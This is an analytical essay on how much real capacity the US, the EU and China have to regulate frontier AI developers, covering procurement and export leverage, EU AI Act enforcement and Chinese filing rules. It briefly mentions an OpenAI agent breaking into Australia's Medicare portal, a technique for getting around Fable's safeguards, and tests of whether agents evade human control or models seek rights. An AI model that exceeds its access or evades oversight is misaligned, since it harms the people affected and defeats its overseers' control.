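This episode suggests that a government's real power over developers may come from leverage outside AI regulation. A government with such leverage does not have to wait for a legislature or show that an incident meets a legal threshold. California could not show that the Hugging Face attack met one.

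### How the levers work

A government that buys AI can write conditions into its contracts, such as tests before delivery, and stop buying from a developer that refuses them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude, Anthropic's main product, before approving it for operational use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Losing these sales hurts a developer more if the government also stops its contractors from using the product.

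Export controls make it illegal to supply certain technology to foreigners without a licence. Under American rules, sharing it with a foreign national inside the US can count as a "deemed export", so a control can apply to a developer's own staff. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing privately to one company. It has sent such "is informed" letters fairly regularly about chips for China, often before publishing a wider restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

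A government could also limit a developer's computing power or electricity. It might refuse permits for a data centre, or use the Defense Production Act to send chips elsewhere, as the president does in *AI 2027*. This would probably work better against a training run than against a release. Taking half the chips from a 100-day run would extend it to about 200 days, but a finished model may already be running in several countries. None of the 2026 cases below involved such limits, so their strength is largely guesswork.

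Officials can also negotiate promises. These are worth most when the government can do something about a broken one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to remove its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

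On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

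At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company, and some agencies cut off Claude that day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under a procurement law meant to keep saboteurs out of national security systems.

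The Pentagon gave its entire rationale in a four-page memo, which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government later backed away from the claim.

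Anthropic kept its two restrictions and sued in two courts. The California court suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August it ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

In Washington, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold a parallel designation under a different procurement law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build restrictions into Claude's design, and that the company's good intentions made no difference. The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but this ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

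On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon was able to change its supplier, but it could not change Anthropic's terms.

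### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

The June letter was much more effective. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the order came with a threat of criminal charges.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence. According to Reuters, Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

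Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time. An order about foreigners therefore also cut off American customers.

The technical basis for the order seems thin, although most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that several older or weaker models could produce the same demonstration. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). CAISI's tests appear to have had little influence.

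Senior officials also helped end the controls. According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned on 1 July.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three promises Anthropic made in return. The company would look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. It also trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises, so the company has a strong reason to keep them.

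### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without any published order. Chief executive Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Tom's Hardware, citing unnamed sources, reports that Lutnick warned Altman not to release it publicly without approval. OpenAI opened a preview on 26 June, but Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that customers first needed clearance from the US government.

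OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* repeats an Axios report that the Commerce Department approved the wider release after further government testing, but adds that officials had not confirmed it. A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need one (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). An author should therefore record the legal basis as "none cited".

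Altman told his staff that the limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model". This is unusually good evidence that the government changed the release, since developers rarely reveal what they would have done otherwise. The recall of Fable, 12 days before Altman's conversation with Lutnick, probably made the request harder to refuse. The recall may not fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before then.

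### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on AI safety. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

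In November the Associated Press reported that the administration still had not explained how it would monitor the companies. Nobody has publicly tied a delayed or altered release to the accord, and no technical advice behind it has been published. Anthropic's promises in June were also negotiated, but Lutnick had named a penalty for breaking them. I would count the accord as evidence that Trump can get the companies to negotiate, and wait for an audit or a changed release before counting it as evidence of anything more.

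### Three indicators of leverage

The first indicator is the government's share of a developer's revenue,

$$s = \frac{G}{R},$$

where $G$ is what the government pays the developer in a year and $R$ is the developer's total revenue for that year. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. In *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), Reuters put the company's annualised revenue at the end of July above $65 billion. On those figures the agreement comes to about 0.15% of revenue:

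$$s \approx \frac{0.1}{65} \approx 0.0015.$$

This estimate is rough. The $65 billion comes from one unnamed source and extrapolates a recent pace to a full year. It also dates from five months after the dispute, when Anthropic was probably larger. With revenue of $10 billion, the share would have been 1%. Other agencies bought Claude too, so the Pentagon agreement doesn't cover all government spending on Claude.

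Even an exact figure would understate the pressure, because it leaves out contractors and other customers who might be afraid to deal with a blacklisted company. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that meant $2 billion, the threatened loss was 20 times the average annual value of the Pentagon agreement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department later described a much narrower ban, under which contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A scenario author should record the direct share and the wider exposure separately.

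The second indicator is the time from the government's decision to the developer's compliance, and the third is whether a court could reverse the decision.

| Case | What the government wanted | Time to compliance | Could a court reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract | No usage restrictions beyond the law | Anthropic never complied | Partly; two courts disagreed under different laws |
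| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No foreign access without a licence | Same day | Untested |
| GPT-5.6 | A limited first release | About two days after the talk with Lutnick | Difficult, with no published order to challenge |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | Unknown | Nothing binding to reverse |

In these cases, the revenue at stake was a poor guide to how quickly Anthropic would comply. The company risked billions of dollars rather than accept the Pentagon's terms, yet within hours it obeyed an export order it thought mistaken. The export order had the force of law and required a pause, while the Pentagon wanted the company to give up restrictions it considered essential to its purpose.

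Court review may come too late to matter in a short episode. The California court suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had challenged the export controls on 12 June and the case had moved equally fast, any relief would have come on 29 June, one day before Lutnick withdrew the controls. Winning would also have been harder, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from most ordinary judicial review, though constitutional claims remain possible. Judges would also have faced a new question, raised in the Harvard Law Review, of whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and receives a reply.

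### Power without a stable purpose

Critics can fairly object that this kind of power is erratic. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about new contract language, saying "we are very close here". By April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and in June it forced the company to withdraw the model's successor. Developers cannot easily plan for demands like these, and Anthropic might have faced all of them even if its model had been safer.

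Governments can also use this leverage for ends other than safety. In the Pentagon dispute, officials used procurement to try to remove two limits that Anthropic had set on the use of Claude. Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable for one of the restricted uses and a danger to civil liberties in the other. If Anthropic had given in, a scenario author who counted every successful use of leverage as safety regulation would have recorded the removal of these limits as a gain for safety.

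Few governments have such power. A state can license a developer's exports only if it has authority over the developer, and most governments buy too little AI to sway a developer by threatening to stop buying. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's control over Fable as a "kill switch". They saw American leverage as a reason to build European models.

The reply to the first two complaints is that a scenario should record what a state can do, whatever its reasons. In June 2026, the US government could take a frontier model off the market in an evening, even if the evidence was weak or the officials disliked the company. An author who left this out would underestimate what a different president could do with the same letter.

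I find this persuasive about a government's ability to act, but erratic decisions may also reveal poor judgement, which is part of capacity too. Suppose a government blocks 60% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones. It can clearly stop releases, but it is hardly better than chance at choosing which ones to stop. The author should give it a high value for leverage and a low value for judgement, and should not average the two.

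Only governments that host a developer or are among its large customers have this leverage, so a scenario author should code it separately for each pair of government and developer. Washington's leverage over Anthropic belongs in the American entry, but a British or European scenario should include it as an outside risk, because a letter from the US Commerce Department could also cut off a model that British or European hospitals and banks depend on.

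## Does sharing enforcement with national authorities strengthen the EU?

The EU is harder to score than Britain because the AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission and authorities in 27 countries. An author who scores only the Commission can point out that it alone supervises frontier models and that it sent binding requests within weeks of gaining its powers. But national authorities supervise most of the products built on those models, which is a reason to score them too. If nobody in Austria or Croatia is checking those products, EU regulation has a gap even if the Commission is highly capable.

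### Who supervises what

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems, the products people use, such as chatbots or programs that sort job applications. Under Article 88, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission entrusts supervision of the models to its AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model but can't use those powers themselves.

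Each country needs at least two kinds of authority for AI systems. A market surveillance authority investigates products on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can obtain a provider's documents, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. A notifying authority approves and monitors the outside bodies that assess certain high-risk products before they go on sale.

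Large developers' own products are mostly an exception. Article 75 of the Act gives the AI Office sole authority over a system when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the model it runs on. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee systems built on a company's own model when they are used in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure or in the courts, as well as some that police forces, border agencies and banks provide.

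Suppose a Spanish start-up sells a recruitment tool built on an OpenAI model. Spain's authorities supervise the tool. If they can't finish an investigation because they lack information about the model, they can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with the information it considers relevant. If OpenAI sold the tool instead, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while national authorities would still supervise the employers who used it.

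Two bodies connect EU and national enforcement. The AI Board, which has one representative from each country, coordinates enforcement but can't give orders to a national authority. The scientific panel supports both the AI Office and the national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A small country can therefore use experts it couldn't afford to employ, although it may have to pay their fees. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Jean Carberry chairs the board and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. Ó hÉigeartaigh is also one of the researchers behind the 24-country assessment of incident reporting.

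Article 70 requires each country to give its authorities adequate money, equipment and staff, including enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, cybersecurity, data protection and the relevant safety risks. Each country must review those needs every year. The article sets no minimum headcount or budget, so two countries could both claim to comply with teams of very different sizes.

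### Which countries had chosen authorities

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of their plans. A month after it, ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) found only seven countries on the Commission's official list. France, Germany and Italy were among those missing.

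The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk, tracks the choices country by country. It reported this position on 17 June 2026:

| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Proposed, announced or only partly designated (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
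| Neither designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

By 9 November, six EU countries still had no national authority and another ten had made only provisional choices, according to Commission-confirmed figures in Oikonomikos Tachydromos' *Ευρώπη: Αδυναμία συνεννόησης για την ΑΙ* (2026). That left 11 with final decisions, 15 months after the deadline. Greece and Estonia had moved out of the bottom group.

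The two counts differ on Hungary. The institute cites a 2025 government decree that names both of its authorities, yet Hungary is one of the six in November. Slovakia is another, although it had draft legislation in June. Denmark's designation law took effect in August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that the country had not yet designated national supervision. The law may not have covered the transparency rules that had just begun to apply. An author should record the legal act and the duties it assigns, because "has an authority" can mean different things.

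Countries have also organised enforcement very differently. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications. Ireland made 15 existing bodies market surveillance authorities and planned a national AI office to coordinate them. Spain created a specialised AI agency in 2023, but by June 2026 the law to settle who would be the country's notifying authority was still a draft.

These designs don't show which country has more capacity. Ireland's 15 bodies could each have one AI specialist or 20. Governments had to report their authorities' money and staff to the Commission by August 2025 and must do so every two years afterwards. A country that hired 50 specialists in September 2025 would not have to report them until August 2027. Article 70 doesn't require anyone to publish the reports, so an author should code a country's resources as unknown unless it releases comparable figures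 itself.

The Commission can bring an infringement procedure against a country that fails to designate an authority. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, asked it to do so in November, and an earlier open letter from 31 organisations (available from epicenter.works) had urged it to act. How the Commission treats these countries is evidence of regulatory capacity, because a central regulator that can't get countries to designate authorities will struggle to make those authorities effective.

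### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, became law just over eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. It postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. National authorities therefore have more time to prepare to enforce those rules, which is their largest task.

The delay is the best evidence so far that weak national administration can hold back the whole EU. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU legislators wrote that compliance had been harder than expected because technical standards and national arrangements for governance and product assessment were late. Countries that had met the deadline had to wait along with the rest. The late standards might have forced a postponement anyway, so it can't be attributed to the national delays alone.

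The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger share of enforcement. The office now has exclusive authority over cases in which one subsidiary trains a model and another sells the product, and over AI in the largest platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert dates the change to 2 August 2026.

Under the preamble, the Commission should give the AI Office adequate staff and money, but the amount is left to the normal budget process. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* partly remedies this by letting the office recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules, though the money arrives only after the office has done the work.

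Since August, national authorities have also enforced the transparency rules and the bans on certain AI practices for systems outside the AI Office's remit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. On 2 December, new bans took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. If the six countries had still not named an authority by then, their residents would have had no designated national body to complain to about such a tool under the Act.

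### What 27 authorities add and what they cost

Supporters of shared enforcement can point to the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit, which had only 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team that size can't monitor every hospital, bank and employer in a market with 24 official languages. A person harmed by an AI system is more likely to complain in their own language to a body they have heard of.

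Sector regulators also know things that AI specialists don't. A medicines regulator can recognise a dangerous dosing recommendation even if it can't explain how the model produced it. Finland has given a role to its medicines and energy regulators, and the Dutch plan includes the central bank. National authorities have to help when the AI Office inspects a company, so the AI Office is stronger when they are capable.

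These advantages matter most for noticing problems. Suppose each of the 27 authorities has only a 5% chance of spotting a particular dangerous product, and any of them can warn the others. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one spots it is

$$1 - 0.95^{27} \approx 0.75.$$

Many weak authorities could therefore do better than a single central one with a 60% chance, though it is optimistic to assume that they are independent. If all 27 rely on the same news reports and the same developer's documentation, they will tend to miss the same things, and the network's chance could be close to 5%.

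Critics of shared enforcement worry about national authorities' expertise. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing AI talent to companies that pay far more, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*. If each of the 27 countries managed to hire two skilled evaluators, and a serious investigation took a team of six, no country could run one alone, but a single office with the same 54 people could run nine at once.

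Divided enforcement can also produce conflicting decisions. The law firm CMS warns of regulatory fragmentation in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. That total averages about 74 authorities per country and presumably includes many existing product regulators. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, similarly argues that national enforcement now poses a greater challenge to the single market than national rules do.

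Firms gain most from a weak authority when they can choose which one to deal with. A company that needs an outside assessment for a high-risk product can go to an approved assessor in another EU country, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. If one country's notifying authority approves a careless assessor, companies from across the EU can have their products certified there, however strict the other 26 countries' authorities are.

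Centralising enforcement can also slow it down. A national authority that suspects a developer's chatbot of breaking the rules can't enforce the Act against the provider if the product falls under the AI Office. It can send the office a reasoned request, and the office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. If the office is overloaded, the national authority may have to wait even if it is well staffed.

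### What data protection enforcement suggests

National authorities have enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, since 2018. A company that operates across Europe deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main EU establishment. For Meta, Google, TikTok and several others, that country is Ireland.

Enforcement of the GDPR against the largest companies has been highly concentrated in a few national authorities. As of May 2025, the three largest fines were Ireland's €1.2 billion fine for Meta, Luxembourg's €746 million fine for Amazon and Ireland's €530 million fine for TikTok. Ireland and Luxembourg together have about 6 million of the EU's 450 million people.

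The Irish cases were slow:

| Company | Inquiry opened | Fine announced | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | December 2018 | September 2021, €225 million | 33 months |
| Meta | August 2020 | May 2023, €1.2 billion | 33 months |
| TikTok | September 2021 | May 2025, €530 million | 44 months |

Large contested cases probably take longer than ordinary ones, so these figures are a poor guide to the typical GDPR complaint. They are still relevant to frontier developers, which are also rich companies with good lawyers.

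The other countries can overrule Ireland through the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities settle disputes between them with binding decisions. The board made Ireland increase the WhatsApp fine, which the Irish authority had proposed to set at €30 million to €50 million. It also made Ireland fine Meta in the 2023 case, where the Irish draft had included no fine. Shared enforcement corrected a lenient decision both times, but it added a stage to the process.

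The AI Act avoids part of this problem. It gives no national authority a comparable lead role, and the AI Office supervises most of the products that frontier developers build on their own models. A developer could not change its model's regulator by moving its European headquarters from Dublin to another capital. Unlike the data protection board, the AI Board cannot bind national authorities, but the Commission can rule on a national measure that another country disputes.

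It is less clear that central enforcement is faster. The Commission fined Google under the Digital Markets Act about 28 months after the company's obligations began, compared with 33 to 44 months for the Irish inquiries. This is weak evidence of an advantage because it rests on one central case under a different law.

### One set of countries, three scores

The November figures show how much depends on the method of scoring. Give each country 2 points for a final choice of authority, 1 for a provisional choice and 0 for none. The average is

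$$\frac{11 \times 2 + 10 \times 1 + 6 \times 0}{27} = \frac{32}{27} \approx 1.2.$$

| Scoring rule | EU value out of 2 | Effect if Slovakia makes a provisional choice | Effect if the developer moves from Ireland to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 27 | 1.2 | Rises by 0.04 | None |
| Weakest member | 0 | None, as five others still have 0 | None |
| Developer's home country (here Ireland) | 2 | None | Falls to 0 |

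The same evidence supports rating the EU as middling, weak or strong. These points measure only whether an authority exists, so an author who has figures for specialist staff should use those instead and apply the same three rules to them.

The rule should depend on the task. An average, preferably weighted by population, is a reasonable measure of how well local authorities protect residents from ordinary AI products. The weakest member's score is the right measure where a company can pick its assessor and sell throughout the EU. The score of the company's home country would suit a law built like the GDPR. For the supervision of a frontier model, an author should instead use the Commission's own score.

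A scenario about frontier developers therefore needs a main EU entry based on the Commission and a second for the network of national authorities. The second entry becomes more important if powerful open-weight models spread, because thousands of companies may build products on models they did not train, and national authorities will supervise most of those companies.

### Enforcement data that could settle the argument

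A useful first measure is how many national requests lead the AI Office to open a case it would not otherwise have opened. If at least a quarter of its cases began this way, national authorities would clearly be helping the EU find problems. This threshold is arbitrary, and a lower one could be defensible for very serious cases. If nearly all the requests concerned products the office was already investigating, national authorities would mostly be adding paperwork.

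To test whether companies exploit weak authorities, researchers would need to know where companies have their high-risk products assessed, how often each assessor rejects one, and how many products later cause harm. Evidence that many foreign companies use an assessor that rejects almost nothing would support the critics. A large number of foreign customers would not be enough by itself, because a good assessor might also attract them by being quick or specialising in their product.

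Finally, investigators could compare how different countries treat the same product. The records should include the dates of the complaint and the decision, the staff time each authority spent, and whether the company corrected the product across the EU or only where an authority objected. National authorities could include this information in the reports they must send to the Commission every year. But most high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so a full year of data on them can't exist before the end of 2028.

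## Does China have more capacity to regulate AI than Western states?

Like the EU, China divides AI enforcement between a central regulator and local offices. But companies in China generally have to go through the local offices before they offer a generative AI service to the public. In the EU, a developer can release a model before answering regulators' questions about it, and in Britain, a developer can legally refuse to have its model tested.

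Matt Sheehan, a specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes a version of the main argument that China has more capacity. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he calls China's AI regulations the world's most extensive and detailed, and judges that they did not dramatically slow innovation.

### How a service gets approved

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the filing system under rules on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. The rules require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers a wide range of services. Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* lists products from a dictionary publisher, an insurer, several hospitals and a household appliance maker.

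The procedure has five main steps:

1. The company works out which route applies. It needs a full filing if it developed, fine-tuned or hosts the model itself, according to Sabio, in *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a commercial guide for foreign companies. If its product only calls a model that someone else has filed, it needs a lighter registration.
2. It assesses the service against national standards, which cover matters such as personal information in the training data.
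3. It applies through the cyberspace office for its area. The national CAC completes full filings, and local offices complete registrations.
4. The model undergoes testing before deployment. The technical standards set out particular tests.
5. Once the service is live, the company has to display the model's name and its filing or launch number.

The latest official count comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) report earlier notices. The April figures below come from subtracting the May and June additions.

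| Date in 2026 | Completed filings | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October | 1,245 | 955 |

In six months, filings rose by 43% and registrations by 80%. These are counts of services, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026) warns that they don't equal the number of models or companies.

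The pace also suggests a limit on how deep the checks can be. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October, or about two a day. At that rate, it takes two weeks to match the "over 30" models that AISI says it has tested since November 2023. Many of the filed services are probably too weak to need AISI's kind of testing. But if the CAC examined each one as closely as AISI examines a frontier model, it would need a far larger staff than any Western testing body has.

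### The withdrawal of AI companions

New rules on human-like AI interaction offer a test of how quickly Chinese companies comply. They apply to services that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual girlfriend. By Digital Policy Alert's dates, a draft appeared on 27 December 2025, the government adopted the final version on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The whole process took 200 days, compared with over three years for the EU AI Act. (Government agencies wrote the Chinese rules, so they are closer to the Commission's procedural regulation than to an act of parliament.)

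Providers must assess an AI companion service before launching it, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They send the results to the provincial cyberspace office, which can inspect a company that skips the assessment (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). App stores must check the paperwork before listing an app.

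The big companies moved early or on time. Tencent's Yuanbao dropped its custom personas in June, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Alibaba's Qwen set 10 July as the shutdown date for its human-like agents and 15 July for other agent features. ByteDance's Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users, also chose 15 July. The reports on Doubao and Qwen came out before those dates, so they record only what the companies announced.

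The fines are too small to explain this. The maximum under the new rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), compared with $1 million in California. But the authorities can also stop a service from registering new users or shut it down, which would cost a company like ByteDance far more.

It is less clear that the companies did what the rules required. The rules ban virtual partners for minors but allow them for adults if the provider meets the safety duties. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that Doubao's notice sent users to a separate companion app, so ByteDance may simply have moved the feature to a product where it is easier to check ages and monitor users. ByteDance attributed the closure to "product adjustment". Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, quote an industry observer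 who thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects.

Vague drafting could also have contributed. Dong and Wang (2026), two Chinese legal scholars, argue that the rules define key concepts poorly and leave it unclear who counts as a regulated provider. A company that doesn't know whether the rules cover it has a reason to switch a feature off.

Even so, coincidence is unlikely to explain why three competitors dropped the same kind of feature within about six weeks. The episode is good evidence that large Chinese companies change their products to meet a regulator's deadline. But they only gave up a side feature, which is little evidence of whether ByteDance would hold back its best model. Chinese companies are also not the only ones that comply on time, since Anthropic took two models offline within hours of receiving an American export letter.

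App stores had helped with enforcement before. According to an August 2023 account by the law firm Han Kun, a leading store said on 31 July that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the licences that earlier Chinese rules required. The generative AI rules took effect two weeks later.

### Machinery built to control content

The opposing case is that China designed this regulatory system for a different problem. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, writes that for most of the past five years the CAC concentrated on what it calls "content security", which means keeping AI from disrupting China's existing controls on what people read online. The CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department.

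A regulator can check for forbidden content by asking a chatbot questions and reading the answers. A team skilled at this may not know how to test whether an AI agent would evade human control.

The filing system also covers only services offered to the public. Models that companies use internally generally fall outside it, as does research and development. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was running on an internal model, so an equivalent Chinese model would probably not have needed a filing.

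Local offices handle registrations, and provincial ones review the assessments of companion services, but local governments also want AI companies to grow and bring jobs. By early August Shanghai had 211 services on its own list, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). An office that wants a bigger list might be lenient, much as a careless assessor in one EU country could attract business from the other 26. Such leniency is plausible but unproven, and the national CAC's control of full filings limits the harm this could do. The obvious way to check would be to compare rejection rates by province.

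National leaders face the same conflict. Sheehan writes that ChatGPT's success alarmed them and made them rethink how to balance controlling technology companies with encouraging them. They gave the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, an unpublicised role coordinating AI policy. Companies don't always comply, either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mentions reports that they resisted another agency's early attempts to take stock of their data.

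The best answer to these objections is that China can apply its existing regulatory system to new risks. Sheehan reports that over roughly two years the CAC and the bodies under it have turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of agents. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 and the national cybersecurity response centre issued a framework that covers loss of control and misuse in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety, and the framework now guides new technical standards. If one of those standards required a test for dangerous capabilities, the CAC could add it to a procedure that companies already follow, whereas the US government would first have to make testing compulsory.

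But writing a standard is easier than enforcing it. In an introductory note to *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of China's national standard for generative AI, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Who tests for catastrophic risks

Asia Society argues that China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. It finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the US, where the people who understand the models are not the officials with the power to stop them.

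The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the body foreigners most often compare with AISI. According to Sheehan, it grew out of a diplomatic problem. In 2024, as the US prepared the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, Chinese experts heard that China would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. After months of competition between agencies, the government settled on an association of existing institutions, which launched in February 2025 at the time of the Paris AI summit.

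*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. Its members include serious institutions, such as Tsinghua University's AI governance institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but the association itself does not test models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as mainly China's voice in international discussions, and Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* noted that it had no secretariat or executive body when it launched. Sheehan has heard that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), but he can't tell whether it has any power beyond that of its members.

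The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, also dates from February 2025. Its leader is Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Asia Society counts it among a handful of institutions building real expertise in evaluation. It also helped write the World Internet Conference's 24-country study of readiness for frontier AI. These accounts contain no evidence that it can make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, so its authority seems to rest on Zeng's reputation and contacts.

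Other bodies do some of the practical testing. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, runs a platform called Fangsheng, which checks models for gender bias, violent content and threats to "public order and morality", according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. One of its benchmarks touches on loss of control, apparently by testing whether a model appeals for rights of its own. The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities, but outsiders know little about its role.

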